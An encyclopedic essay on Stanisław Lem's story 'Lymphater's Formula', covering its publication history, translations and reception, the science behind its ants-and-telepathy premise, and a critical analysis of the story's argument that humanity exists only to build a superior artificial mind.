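# Stanisław Lem's "Lymphater's Formula" (1961), a story about an intelligence that supersedes humanity

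## The story, its publication and its translations

"Lymphater's Formula" (in Polish "Formuła Lymphatera") is a science fiction short story that the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) published in Warsaw in 1961. Its narrator, the ruined mathematician Ammon Lymphater, tells a stranger how he built an artificial mind far beyond any human one, concluded that it would make humanity unnecessary, and destroyed it the same night. Readers today would call that mind a superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every mental task.

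The war interrupted Lem's medical studies in Lwów (now Lviv). He resumed them afterwards at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, but refused to sit the final examinations. According to a Russian booklet, Art. Lebedev Studio's *Мир литературных героев*, he did not want to become a military doctor, because the army had taken all his friends and never let them go. He worked as an assistant at a research institute and wrote stories on the side for money. His first science fiction novels, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Lem, Stanisław*, suffer from some of the conventions of socialist realism, the official style of the Stalinist years. His most productive period began after 1956. In 1961 he published the novels *Solaris*, *Return from the Stars* and *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub*, as well as *Księga robotów* ("The Book of Robots"), the collection in which "Lymphater's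 Formula" first appeared. Like the story, *Solaris* is about people facing an intelligence they cannot match. Its scientists fail to understand an alien ocean that covers a whole planet and may be a mind, whereas the intelligence in "Lymphater's Formula" is man-made.

The story draws on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field took shape in the 1940s, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and corrects itself, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature and a body does with its own. If the same mathematics describes both machines and bodies, an engineer might hope to build a brain, and some cyberneticians tried to build working models of one. Lem had already written about such questions in *Dialogi* (1957), a book of philosophical dialogues.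 Lymphater, the story's mathematician, speaks of Wiener and of the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, whose school trained one of Lymphater's teachers. He recalls that everything looked simple at first, then turned into a mathematical swamp in which the engineers who built chess-playing and translating machines could hardly talk to the theorists.

### Plot and form

The full story is in Lem's 1996 collection, titled *Máscara* in Spanish. Lymphater, who is sixty and looks like a beggar, approaches a man in a café who has just bought two scientific journals and asks to look through them. He does not find what he fears, and says he has another two weeks of peace. Over coffee he explains that as a young assistant he left his professor for cybernetics and then took up zoology. The behaviour of ants gave him the idea of a mind that would know the world without having to learn about it. A dying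 ant specialist named Shentarl encouraged him, but Van Gaelis, who won a Nobel Prize for a machine that learns, refused him any support. The university dismissed him and he began to drink. Then a relative he hardly knew left him property worth a million, including a plantation in Brazil. After three more years of work, eleven in all, he switched the being on. It addressed him by name through an old loudspeaker that he had never wired to the apparatus, told him he had nothing to fear, and described humanity as its own preparatory phase. By nightfall Lymphater understood that people would no longer matter beside such a mind, and he smashed the apparatus and poured acid over it. The being knew of his decision while he was still forming it. It did not resist, and told him only that others would build it again and that it would return. Ever since, he has searched each new issue of the journals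 for a sign that someone has found the same path. People take him for a madman who wrecked a failed machine, and at the end he wishes they were right, because then he could die in peace.

Lymphater says he began his research in the seventies, so for the first readers the whole confession was set decades in the future. Yet the Earth in the story has three billion inhabitants, about as many as it had when Lem wrote.

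The entire text is Lymphater's speech. It starts in the middle of the encounter, with Lymphater apologizing for following a man from a bookshop after seeing him through the window buying *Biophysics* and *Abstracts*. (An abstracts journal prints short summaries of new papers. Lymphater cannot afford it.) Lem prints none of the man's words, so the reader has to infer them from Lymphater's replies. The man offers coffee and evidently food as well, which Lymphater declines, though he concedes that his face may suggest hunger. The man is a thirty-year-old mathematician, and Lymphater remembers his article from the year before on an obscure point of geometry. When they discuss theories of artificial intelligence, the man seems to admit that he knows little about them, and Lymphater is relieved because he can worry less about letting a detail slip.

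Lymphater has told his story several times but has always held back whatever would allow someone to check it. He says two equations on a napkin would be enough to make a mathematician understand, but he does not write them down. He is being cautious, because anyone who had the formula could repeat the work. The omission also spares Lem from having to invent the formula.

Lymphater is the only narrator, so the reader has no independent account of him or his invention. The Polish literary scholar Piotr Krywak points out in *„Formuła Lymphatera” Stanisława Lema* (2006) that Lymphater could equally well be a tragic genius or a fugitive from an asylum, and that Lem leaves the choice to the reader. The reader must judge the invention too. Shentarl and the being speak at some length, but only as Lymphater quotes them, and he admits that he rambles and can no longer keep to his thread.

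### The Ijon Tichy heading

In the first edition of *Księga robotów*, the Warsaw publisher Iskry listed "Lymphater's Formula" in the table of contents under the heading "From the memoirs of Ijon Tichy", although nobody in the story is called Tichy. Tichy is Lem's best-known recurring character, a space traveller whom Krywak calls a Munchausen of the future. His adventures fill *The Star Diaries*, which Lem began to publish in book form in 1957 and kept enlarging. They fall into two cycles: numbered voyages, most of them farcical, and a darker set of memoirs in which Tichy meets inventors on Earth. Later Polish editions of "Lymphater's Formula" dropped the heading and placed the story in volumes of Lem's standalone pieces, among them *Opowiadania* (Kraków, 1969), a selection of 1996 and the collected works of 2003. Lem never included it in *The Star Diaries*, though he added other Tichy stories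 to that book, some of them written much later.

Krywak, of the Pedagogical University of Kraków, calls the matter a "problemik" (a little problem) and considers two explanations. Either the publisher made a mistake that went unnoticed in the proofs, or Lem meant the story for the memoirs and later changed his mind. Krywak's one argument against a mistake is that Lem was known to care about the form of his books and watched his editors' work closely, so he would hardly have missed such an error when he corrected the proofs.

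This argument from character is not a strong one. According to Krywak, the heading applied to two texts, "Lymphater's Formula" and the piece after it. If only the second belonged to Tichy, a heading set one line too high would have produced the contents page that Iskry printed, and a careful author can miss such a mistake. Krywak does not discuss this possibility.

There is much better evidence on whether the silent listener could be Tichy. The story shares a motif with the memoirs. In the first of them, Tichy remarks that unrecognised inventors and scholars have always been drawn to him as if to a magnet, and Lymphater is certainly one of those. Nearly everything else differs. Tichy always narrates the memoirs, quoting and judging the inventors, whereas here the inventor talks and the listener keeps his opinions to himself. Tichy visits the inventors or receives them at home, and each time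 he sees the invention himself, whether it is a time machine or a soul shut up in a crystal. Lymphater's listener meets him in a public place and cannot see the being, because it no longer exists.

Lymphater credits his listener with work on the "comitants" of "affinors". Krywak looked these words up and found that they are real terms in geometry, though they sound like the joke words Lem scatters through *The Star Diaries*. A specialist in this field needs a settled life and a steady post, so Krywak thinks it would border on the absurd to give such work to a cosmic vagabond.

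The tone does not fit the Tichy stories either. Their inventors are grotesques who inspire laughter or disgust. Corcoran has a grey moustache that looks gnawed off at one side, Decantor squints and has one brown eye and one green, and the left half of Molteris's face seems to have stopped growing before the right. They want fame or money, or to feel like God, and their machines mostly make them suffer for it. Lymphater inspires pity. He is shabby, shy, hungry and careful of his dignity, and he wanted only to show that his invention was possible. Krywak goes on to make a long moral comparison between Lymphater and these inventors, based on the story's view of evolution.

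From this Krywak infers that Lem most probably wrote the story to add to the memoirs, saw that it departed too far from their pattern, and from then on treated it as an independent work. Because it goes deeper than the other memoirs and reverses their form, it could have closed the cycle. Any such plan lapsed when Lem kept writing about Tichy in *The Futurological Congress* and several later books.

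Krywak says openly that the case for linking the story to the Ijon Tichy cycle is circumstantial. Krywak notes that one could ask a living author, but that authors forget and some prefer not to tell, and so argues from the texts alone, citing no letter, manuscript or remark of Lem's. The claim is also stronger in the English abstract than in the Polish article. In the Polish text, Krywak writes that the story "could" have formed the end of the series, and reserves "most probably" for the weaker claim that Lem wrote it as an addition. In the abstract, Krywak calls it "most probably written as the ultimate closing chapter". Every difference that would explain why Lem took the story out of the cycle is equally a reason to doubt that he ever wrote it for the cycle. The hypothesis is a reasonable guess that a document from the publisher's files could overturn. It seems almost certain that the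 listener is not Tichy, although some catalogues, including BookBrainz in its entry *Formuła Lymphatera*, still list the story under the Ijon Tichy series.

### Translations and reviews

Readers in the Eastern bloc had early translations of the story, in Russian (1963), Hungarian (1966) and Bulgarian (1969). The Russian version spells the hero's name Лимфатер, which is transliterated as "Limfater", a form occasionally used in English.

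A German recording of the story dates from 1973. The printed German text followed in 1976, when Irmtraud Zimmermann-Göllheim translated it for the collection *Nacht und Schimmel*. The German title, recorded in BookBrainz's entry *Die Lymphatersche Formel*, turns the inventor's name into an adjective, as German does with the formulas of real mathematicians. Joanna Orzechowska's Spanish translation appeared much later in *Máscara*, the Spanish version of the Polish selection of 1996. None of the collection's thirteen stories had appeared in Spanish before. Its editors explain that Lem's Polish publishers arranged his short fiction in cycles, such as the tales of the pilot Pirx or *The Cyberiad*, and that the stories that fitted no cycle were repeatedly overlooked. The same explanation would apply in other countries.

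Antonia Lloyd-Jones's English translation begins on page 221 of Lem's *The Truth and Other Stories*, which MIT Press published on 14 September 2021 with a foreword by the American novelist Kim Stanley Robinson. It is very probably the first English translation, though the publisher does not seem to have said so of this story specifically. According to the press release, only three of the book's twelve stories had appeared in English before. Two of them are "Darkness and Mildew" and "Invasion from Aldebaran", which Lloyd-Jones had translated for Raczynska and Page's anthology *Lemistry* (2011). The only other Lem story in that anthology, "The Lilo", is not in the 2021 collection. The third story has not been identified, but no other English printing of "Lymphater's Formula" has been found.

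Translators and critics refer to the being in different ways. Lloyd-Jones writes "he", and Orzechowska capitalizes the Spanish pronoun, *Él*, as one would for God. Krywak uses *Nadistota*, "superbeing". Some synopses use "It".

English-language reviewers took *The Truth and Other Stories* as a major find and gave "Lymphater's Formula" a sentence or two each. Publishers Weekly wrote that in the story "the planet is doomed by humanity's inexorable if unwitting efforts to replace itself". The second half of that is a fair summary, but "doomed" overstates the case. The being promises not to harm people, and Lymphater believes it, but he dreads that they will no longer matter.

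*Paul Di Filippo Reviews Stanisław Lem’s The Truth and Other Stories*, published in the science fiction magazine Locus, compares the story with Arthur C. Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953). In Clarke's story, a computer helps Tibetan monks list all the names of God, and once the list is complete the stars begin to go out. In both stories a machine completes the task for which humanity existed. The difference, Di Filippo writes, is that Lem has much to say about evolution's "blind drives" and about how people may be removing themselves from the top of creation. He also cites the story, without complaint, as proof that Lem did not shy away from "big info-dumps", the genre's term for long stretches of explanation. The description is accurate, since well over half of the monologue is over before Lymphater switches anything on, and most of that part is an argument about brains, birds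 and ants.

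## From ants to a mind that knows without learning

Lymphater gave up on the cybernetics theorists before he had any idea of his own. He decided to start again as if Wiener and McCulloch had never existed, enrolled in a course on the nervous systems of animals, and worked his way up from mussels. After two years he reached the human brain and wanted to laugh. Anatomists had given poetic names to parts whose functions they did not understand, such as the *cornu ammonis*, or "horn of Ammon".

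He also objected to his colleagues' assumption that the human brain was the best thinking machine conceivable, and that an artificial brain could rival it only by resembling it. Lymphater tells a joke about an ant that has never seen an elephant and, when asked what one is, replies that an elephant is a very, very big ant.

### Inherited knowledge and the insects

Birds and insects start life with most of the knowledge they will need. Human beings spend half their lives studying and then find, Lymphater complains, that three quarters of what they learned was useless. He thinks being born without knowledge is a handicap, though most people regard it as the source of human strength. Since insects have no cerebral cortex and birds have hardly any, he concludes that the cortex is an organ for learning and that learning stands in the way of something better. Without that obstacle, knowledge would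 accumulate from one generation to the next, until a descendant of Leonardo da Vinci made Newton and Einstein look like imbeciles.

That last step is a mistake. Ants have their instincts because, over many generations, ants that behaved unsuitably left fewer offspring, not because they inherit what their mothers learned. Einstein's child would not be born knowing relativity even if people had no cortex. But Lymphater is right that heredity stores a great deal of practical knowledge, and Lem later argued this in earnest in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long essay on the future of technology. He ranks chromosomes above brains for capacity, speed and miniaturization. He writes that chromosomes, although they understand nothing, produce organisms fitted to the ocean floor or to the quantum character of light.

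Lymphater explains why neither birds nor ants became intelligent. Birds descend from reptiles and were stuck with the plan of the reptile brain. Insects had a better chance because their nervous system consists of paired ganglia, or clusters of nerve cells. Humans keep a remnant of such a system in the nerves that run the heart and the gut, which nobody has to learn to use. But the insects' ancestors, the onychophorans (velvet worms), came ashore with tracheae, simple tubes that carry air from the surface of the body to the cells. Beyond a certain size these tubes supply too little oxygen, and evolution cannot take a design apart and start again, as an engineer would. Insects therefore stayed small, and so did their nervous systems.

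Much of this is sound. As *Adaptive respiration patterns by antlion larvae support the chthonic hypothesis* explains, air enters an insect through valves on the sides of its body, and ever finer tubes deliver the oxygen directly to the tissues. Oxygen also affects size. The review *Insect Decline in the Anthropocene* reports that relatives of the dragonflies grew to unprecedented sizes in the Carboniferous period, 359 to 299 million years ago, after oxygen had peaked at 30 to 35 per cent of the air, compared with about 21 per cent today. Lymphater places his giant insects much later, in the Mesozoic, and attributes their size to the warm climate. Cannell (2024), in *The possible adaption of the human respiratory system to past atmospheres*, writes that the crow-sized flying insects of the Permian depended on oxygen-rich air, but that ground beetles were the same size as now. The weakest part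 of Lymphater's argument is his undefended assumption that a larger insect would have become intelligent.

### The ants on the plateau

Lymphater first meant to copy an insect's nervous system in electronics, then decided that an engineer had no reason to repeat evolution's errors. Krywak sees this as the main difference between Lymphater and the inventors Tichy meets, who copy or improve on what nature has made. Ants inherit most of their behaviour and can learn a little, since experimenters have conditioned their reflexes. Lymphater was left wondering whether they ever did anything they had neither inherited nor learned.

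He found no answer in print, because nobody had asked. So he telephoned Shentarl, who was bedridden with leukaemia and used a mirror and a pair of long tongs to take books from his shelves. Among them Lymphater saw works by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shentarl's own monograph recognized only inherited and learned behaviour, but he had changed his mind, and the reason was *Acanthis rubra willinsoniana*, a red ant from the Amazon basin. (Lem made the species up. The real genus *Acanthis* consists of finches.)

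A researcher named Willinson was transporting live ants when his jeep fell into a crevice and scattered them over a stony plateau. The ants had never left the forest, yet they set to work at once as if they had spent their lives among rocks. They behaved as though they knew that their only prey there would be a creature called *Quatrocentix eprantissiaca*, and that they had to hide in the crevices to hunt it. Another specialist, Loreto, thought the species probably came from the mountains or had ancestors in the desert. Shentarl replied that it did not come from the mountains and that Loreto was a fool.

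Lymphater now distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. Evolution builds inherited knowledge into an animal, and the animal acquires learned knowledge through its senses during its life. A priori knowledge here means knowledge of the world that is neither inherited nor learned. Philosophers usually use the term more narrowly, for truths such as those of arithmetic, which a person can know without relying on experience. The hiding place of an animal on a Brazilian plateau is a different sort of fact, because it could easily have been otherwise. Lymphater begins to quote the empiricists' Latin maxim that nothing is in the understanding that was not earlier in the senses, but breaks off to reject it.

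The ants may not need a priori knowledge. Shentarl rules out inheritance because a forest ant has no use for an instinct about rocks, but a more general instinct would be enough, such as one to lie in wait in narrow gaps, which bark and roots also provide. Shentarl should also have offered some evidence against Loreto's suggestion.

The figures weaken the case further. When Lymphater wrote to Willinson, he learned that only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the ants had built traps for the prey. The colony had about a thousand members, so the theory rests on two to four ants. Ordinary variation could account for so few, since an inherited quirk that goes unnoticed in the forest might become conspicuous on bare rock. Natural selection could have preserved such quirks long before the experiment, but selection on the plateau cannot explain the traps, because the ants acted immediately.

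Willinson's trials do not rule out learning either. During his month on the plateau, he would have had to watch a thousand ants continuously to be sure that the trap-builders had not come across the prey, followed its scent or imitated one another. He repeated the trial twice with the same result, but Lem does not mention whether he used new ants, and ants from the first trial would have had time to learn. The ants also had their eyes and antennae throughout. A proper test would offer inexperienced ants a choice of crevices, with the prey sealed inside some of them so that no scent or vibration escaped. If the ants still chose correctly more often than expected by chance, there would be an effect for Shentarl to explain.

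Lymphater considers a more modest idea, that the ant's nervous system might build a model of a new situation within seconds and adapt to it. Such an ant would be astonishingly clever, but it would still be working from what it sensed. He remarks that one must first have the facts, and that the ant "of course" obtains them without the senses. He has no evidence for this claim, and everything he does afterwards depends on it.

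### Why evolution left the ability unused

If a priori knowledge exists, it is odd that so few animals have it. Lymphater first compares it to the wheel, which evolution never produced because half a wheel is useless, whereas a wing could develop from a leg or a fin and be useful at every stage. But the ant seems to have a half-finished form of this ability, which undermines the comparison. Its nervous system is no different from that of other ants. Its abdomen contains a unique substance, acanthoidin, but chemists have not fully worked out the structure, and he drops the matter.

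Lymphater turned to telepathy and clairvoyance, and sent for the reports of J. B. Rhine, an American who tested such claims in the laboratory with cards and dice. By Lymphater's reckoning, 95 per cent of the cases were hysteria, fraud and confusion, 4 per cent were uncertain, and 1 per cent remained unexplained. He drew up tables and found that the rates in people, like those in the ants, never exceeded 1 per cent. He concedes that the more precision he demanded, the less certain his results became. One would expect this if there were nothing to find. In *Summa Technologiae* Lem reports Spencer Brown's argument against Rhine's statistics: long random sequences occasionally produce striking runs that later disperse by themselves, so an experimenter testing for something that does not exist will still see "significant" deviations.

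Lymphater's next clue was heat. The plateau had been as hot as 50 °C in the shade. When the days cooled to about 14 °C, the ants remained lively, but almost all of them stopped building traps. Birds, whose bodies are at around 40 °C, find their way even under a starless sky. He inferred that the ability depends on a chemical reaction that warmth favours. Living things speed up their reactions with catalysts, and for a long time he could not see why they had not done so with this one. The reason was that catalysis denatures the protein, which loses its structure and coagulates like the white of a boiled egg. The reaction works best in protein that is already dead. Lymphater supposes that the Mesozoic reptiles had the ability more strongly than the ants and died out because of it, and that acanthoidin acts as a brake that saves the ant from the same end.

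Life does run close to such a limit. The proteins of the human body break down above about 42 °C, Cannell notes, and similar temperatures kill dogs, cattle and giant hornets. No biologist has reason to think that a protein acquires knowledge as it breaks down. Within the story, though, the idea is ingenious, because it answers an objection Lem raised in *Summa Technologiae*. If telepathy were real, he argued, natural selection would have made use of it. Wolves could keep formation in a dark wood, and deep-sea fish would not need their feeble lights to find a mate. If moths, dogs and people all have the ability, their Mesozoic ancestors must have had it too, yet after two or three billion years of evolution it is still barely detectable in thousands of experiments. Lymphater could answer that the Mesozoic animals did develop it and died out as a result.

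### The formula and the being

Lymphater took about six more months to get a first design on paper. The chemistry allowed exactly two versions, and he chose the simpler. From what Lymphater says, his formula seems to state the conditions that such a system has to meet, and the arrangement of its parts follows from them. He says that someone who knows no geometry, if given three rods of equal length and told to join them so that every end touches another, will make an equilateral triangle without having planned one. Lymphater built the being in the same way, following a topological diagram (a plan of what connects to what) without understanding why it had to look like that.

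He had also proved that the machine satisfied the conditions of Turing's universal machine and of Gödel's theorem. A universal Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a programmer can set out step by step. The mention of Gödel is harder to interpret, since his theorem concerns the limits of what formal systems can prove, not machines. Meeting these conditions would not give the being any facts about the world.

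The apparatus used protein-like solutions and silicon-based gels. Lymphater ran out of space in the laboratory, so he carried some 28,000 components up to the attic and connected them through holes in the ceiling. He gave the apparatus no microphones, photocells or other sensors because he wanted it to work like the brain of a telepath, or of a bird on a starless night. To start it he had to kill it, by heating the clear solution for about three hours until it turned white and began to coagulate. The temperature kept rising after he switched off the heaters, then wavered and fell. His papers flew across the room, and he heard a murmur like suppressed laughter.

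Lymphater finds what he takes for a trace of this intelligence in the ants, and he builds the being himself to work in a state that no organism survives. He does not find the intelligence already existing in nature, contrary to some short descriptions of the story.

It could read his mind at once, and it said it already knew everything about human beings. It told him that its knowledge of everything else was spreading outwards as a sphere at the speed of light. It would know the Sun after eight minutes, the whole Solar System after four hours, Alpha Centauri after four years, and eventually the most distant galaxies. At one point it said the radius was a billion kilometres, which light covers in just under an hour. Lymphater destroyed it within about a day, when the sphere had reached no star except the Sun. *Irreconcilable Truths of Our Evolution*, Lindsay Semel's review in Asymptote, calls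 it an "omniscient mechanical brain", which describes what it would have become.

Other short descriptions call the being non-conscious, which is also wrong. Lymphater speaks of its consciousness of the universe, and says that if human consciousness is a candle flame, the being's is a blinding sun. He says that starting it up killed it biologically but not psychically. It refers to itself as "I", promises to remember him, theorizes about its own existence and, as he comes to believe, wants something. Lem gives no hint that Lymphater is mistaken about its consciousness, though a sceptic could object, as with any talking machine, that fluent speech does not prove that it feels anything. The error may come from confusing the being with evolution, which Lymphater repeatedly calls blind.

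### Knowledge without a channel

Information theory, which both Lymphater and Shentarl had studied, leaves no room for a priori knowledge of this kind. Shannon measured information as a reduction in uncertainty. Suppose that the prey is equally likely to be in any of eight crevices. The uncertainty about its position, written H(X), is then three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it. The information that the state of an ant's brain, Y, carries about the position is

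I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the state of the brain. If nothing connects the brain with the crevices, all three bits remain and the information is zero. The ant will pick the right crevice one time in eight, however intelligent it is. A related theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that no amount of computation on a signal can increase the information it contains about its source.

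Inherited and learned knowledge both satisfy this requirement. An animal is connected with its surroundings through its senses during its life, and a species through natural selection over generations, as ants that hide in the wrong places starve and leave no offspring. A priori knowledge of where the prey is hiding would have no such connection. Pure reasoning cannot supply this kind of knowledge either. A mind that somehow started with the laws of physics could work out a great deal about how stars burn, but not that the man in front of it is called Lymphater.

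If the being has a channel that physicists have yet to discover, as the sphere expanding at the speed of light seems to suggest, then it has a sense after all, and the problem is one of physics rather than information theory. The story's timing is impossible. A signal sent to the Sun takes eight minutes to get there and another eight to return. If the being only received signals already on their way, it would have known about the Sun immediately. For it to know the Sun after eight minutes, and to talk about it in a laboratory on Earth at that moment, the signal would have to travel out at the speed of light and return instantly.

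Lem did not believe in such powers. In *Summa Technologiae* he concludes that even if some unknown phenomenon lies behind the statistics, it has nothing to do with extrasensory perception. He also proposes a simple test for people who claim to move objects by thought, which is to shift the spot of light on a sensitive galvanometer by a thousandth of a millimetre. The being in the story would easily pass this test, since it can use a loudspeaker that isn't wired up.

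The plot depends on the device even though it is impossible. Van Gaelis's learning machine had the reactions of a fourteen-month-old child. A machine like that takes years to grow up, so its makers can decide what to show it and notice when it begins to overtake them. But the being surpasses Lymphater on its first day, while he is still the only person who knows it exists. It has also learned nothing from anyone, so people have nothing left to offer to teach it.

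## The claim that evolution made humans to build their successor

The being's first words were "At last". It said it would not forget Lymphater, who was too stunned to answer. It asked why he was afraid of it, told him he still had plenty of time, and congratulated him. It said that it was the first of the two possible solutions to his problem.

The intelligence talks quietly for a long time, with pauses, and occasionally mentions something it has just learned about another planet as its knowledge reaches the orbits of Mars and Jupiter. It says that all life from the trilobites to the lemurs was its embryo or its egg. People were part of the egg too, it says, but are now dispensable. It will do nothing to them because it does not intend to become a parricide. According to its theory of its own origin, evolution was its midwife and tried desperately to bring it into the world, but failed because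 evolution lacked reason. Evolution therefore created human beings, who had reason and could help.

Lymphater admits that he had hardly thought about what would happen once the machine worked. He blamed his fear on old superstitions and kept thinking of the being as just another mechanical brain, though an incredibly intelligent one. He saw his mistake only after nightfall. Hoping that the being would serve humanity made no more sense than expecting people to put their science and culture at the service of eels. It would feel no more gratitude toward people than people feel toward the boneless fish they evolved from. He did not expect a revolt of the machines, however, which he calls a tale for frightening children.

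Lymphater most dreaded the being's help. It was willing to answer questions and had every answer, so inventors, philosophers and teachers would have nothing left to do, and humanity would come to depend on it and stagnate. He also feared that if people resisted, it would treat them as they treat caterpillars, wolves and mosquitoes, which they get rid of without hating them. The being never threatened this, but Lymphater inferred it, and the inference qualified his belief in the promise that nobody would come to harm.

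That night he also realised that the being's only wish was for the second version of the formula to exist. (The verb in the Spanish text could also mean that the wish was Lymphater's, but he would hardly say that he had found out his own wish.) This version is nearly seven times as complicated as the first, and he does not know what it would do. He wonders whether it would grasp the whole universe directly, without waiting for its knowledge to spread. It might be a synthetic god, and surpass the being as the being had surpassed humanity.

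Lymphater decided to destroy the being, which he calls his artificial son, although it had promised not to kill him. He says it knew that it could not stop him, but he was still surprised that it did not try. It told him that it did not care whether its time came today, in two hundred years or in a thousand. He had got a little ahead of the others, and when his successor destroyed the next prototype, another inventor would come, and then a third. It said that most of the early branches of the human family had died out as well, but that a higher species can no longer disappear once it has appeared. Within a day Lymphater had crushed the gel batteries, and at dawn he ran out of the laboratory half drunk on acid fumes, with his hands burnt and bleeding.

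The being's calm is hard to interpret. A second apparatus built from the same formula would be another of its kind, and few people would accept death calmly because someone like them would be born later. Perhaps the being did not think of itself as an individual. It says "I will return", as though there could only ever be one of it. Or perhaps it was making the best of a situation it could not change.

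In the Spanish text, Lymphater dates his last night of work to exactly twenty-seven years before the conversation in the café. But he also says that he began nearly thirty years ago and took eleven, which would make it about nineteen years, and Krywak likewise writes of something over a decade. Nobody has published the idea since. Lymphater is sure that someone will, because he reached it by patient thinking, without divine inspiration, and anyone could do the same. He has also come to repeat as his own the being's theory that evolution created people for a task it could not carry out alone.

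### The being's argument

The theory is a version of human succession, the idea that humanity will, or should, give way to a more capable kind of mind that it has made. It runs as follows:

1. Evolution could not produce a mind like the being directly.
2. It could produce a reasoning animal able to build one.
3. Humans are therefore a means to that mind and not an end in themselves.
4. Once the mind exists, humans are superfluous.

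Within the story, evolution could not have produced the being. Natural selection works only on things that live and reproduce, and the reaction behind the being's knowledge works best in dead protein, so selection had no living intermediate forms to act on. The being's own explanation, that evolution lacks reason, is weaker, because evolution produced eyes and wings without it. A builder who can plan does not need living intermediate forms, and if Lymphater is telling the truth, his success proves that humans are such builders.

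The being could not have arisen without people, but it does not follow that people were a means of producing it. Mammals probably would not have taken over the land without the asteroid that killed the large dinosaurs, but the asteroid did not strike in order to make room for them. Something is a means only if somebody intends the end. The being denies that evolution has any reason, yet credits it with desperate efforts. Lymphater is no more consistent. He compares evolution to a sculptor who cannot see his own works, but elsewhere talks of its tricks, its patience and the slaughter of its own children.

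Lindsay Semel helps to explain this way of talking in a review for Asymptote, writing that Lymphater, at the height of his fervour, uses the word "evolution" in place of God. The being goes on to speak of evolution as a woman and a midwife. The feminine pronoun proves little, because *ewolucja* is a feminine noun in Polish, but Lem chose the word "midwife", and at the end he has Lymphater speak of "our mother, evolution". In a religious account of creation, humans can have a purpose because their creator had one. Lymphater and the being drop the creator but still give humans a purpose. Either may have picked up the habit from the other, since Lymphater tells the whole story after meeting the being, and the being could read his mind.

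The Polish literary scholar Jarzębski (2006) argues in *Modele ewolucji u Lema* that people cannot grasp evolution as a meaningful process, so they turn it into stories with a plot. These stories make a spontaneous process, subject to chance, look planned, which strict science does not allow. Jarzębski cites the Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley, who called evolution "not an explanation of the cosmic process" but a general description of its method and results.

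Lymphater's own account includes plenty of chance. He blames a stupid accident for the insects' breathing tubes, and money from a childless bachelor's will paid for his own work. If evolution had a plan for the being, it depended on that bequest.

Humans can still be called a tool without implying a purpose. Some things can exist only if somebody makes them. Selection produced makers because intelligence and skill helped them survive, and one of them made the being. In that sense humans were a necessary stage on the way to it, just as blacksmiths were necessary for the steam engine but did not exist for its sake.

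Lem later gave the idea of people as tools another meaning. In *Golem XIV*, written in the early 1970s, a military supercomputer takes up philosophy and lectures people about their origins. *Votum separatum*, a page on Lem's official website, quotes Golem's view that organisms serve to pass on the genetic code "and nothing more", and that natural selection has nothing to do with progress. On this view, people are carriers for their genes, and evolution has no successor planned for them. In a comment on the book, Lem wrote that he shared many of Golem's views on the "accidental creation of man", though Golem expressed them with more pathos, but he rejected Golem's call for people to "abandon the human being". These remarks came after "Lymphater's Formula", but they are a reason not to assume that the being in that story speaks for Lem.

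If the argument did work, it would also apply to the being, which would only prepare the way for the one made by the second version of the formula. Only two versions are possible, so that second being would presumably be the last, and Lem gives no hint of what it would be for. Jarzębski finds the same difficulty in the larger scheme of *Summa Technologiae*, where reason moves from living creatures into machines and finally takes over the matter of whole galaxies. Jarzębski asks why reason should spread to the ends of the cosmos if it then dies with the cosmos.

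"Superfluous" always means superfluous for some purpose. Once the being exists, nobody needs people in order to build it, but that doesn't make them worthless. (It might still need them to build a second version, since Lymphater has only seen it talk through a loudspeaker and scatter some papers.) To get from "surpassed" to "worthless", the argument needs a further premise, that only the best mind has any worth. People still run marathons although a bicycle would be quicker, and parents do not lose their worth when a child outdoes them. Lymphater comes close to holding the missing premise. He tells his listener that people with no feeling for mathematics have always seemed to him crippled and terribly poor, a standard by which most of the three billion people alive had little worth even before the being existed.

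His worry about stagnation is more serious, because it does not depend on ranking minds. A researcher who could get any answer by asking would lose the chance to be the first to find it, and for Lymphater this was most of what made life worth living. His prediction that everyone else would stop thinking is a guess about psychology, and students willingly work through problems that others solved centuries ago. He also does not weigh the loss against any benefit, though he says the being had the solution to all human problems, and one of those was the leukaemia that killed Shentarl.

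Even if evolution had made people to build the being, that would not settle whether they should. If a couple have a child so that someone will take over the farm, the child may owe them something for other reasons, but their plan alone creates no duty to farm. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case do not by themselves yield statements about what ought to be. So even if humanity will give way to such a mind, it does not follow that it should. Huxley, in the book that Jarzębski quotes, argued that moral progress consists in resisting the cosmic process.

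### Krywak and "Lymphater's syndrome"

Krywak accepts much more of the being's theory. On this reading, evolution has neither consciousness nor morals, but it has a goal, the creation of ever more perfect beings, and humanity is the instrument that gets it out of a dead end. The inventors in the Ijon Tichy stories never served that goal because they only imitated nature. One of them, Zazul, makes a copy of himself, which kills him and takes his place. Another, Diagoras, breeds a new species that also kills its maker. Lymphater, by contrast, creates something that nature could not, and then kills it.

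Krywak judges Lymphater more kindly than those inventors because he acted from curiosity. The scene with Shentarl supports this reading, since Lymphater shakes his head when the old man asks whether women, money or a career might keep him from his work. But he does have some vanity. He named the machine *Apparatus Universalis Lymphateri* and expected Van Gaelis to recognise the greatness of his proposal.

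Krywak uses the term "Lymphater's syndrome" for what Lymphater suffers after his success, when he discovers that the same act can be good from one point of view and bad from another. By reason he should go along with nature, but by his human values he should resist, so whatever he does violates one of them. Krywak thinks this makes him a tragic figure and also frees him from blame, because an act that nature makes necessary is neither right nor wrong. Destroying the being preserved humanity's rule over the world for a while, but from outside the human point of view it was a childish rebellion that delayed a replacement already certain to happen.

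Krywak directs this claim against the existentialists, whose ideas were fashionable in Poland around 1960. In Krywak's summary, they held that people are infinitely free and responsible, treated it as dogma that evolution had ended with *Homo sapiens*, and failed to see that people still belong to a process they do not control.

This argument depends on evolution having a goal. Krywak calls it absurd to attribute morality to evolution, but attributing a goal to it is the same kind of mistake. Without that goal, Lymphater has no natural purpose to follow and cannot work out by logic which side to take. Necessity is also a poor excuse for him, because Krywak describes his situation as a tragic choice, and if he had a choice, he can be held responsible for it.

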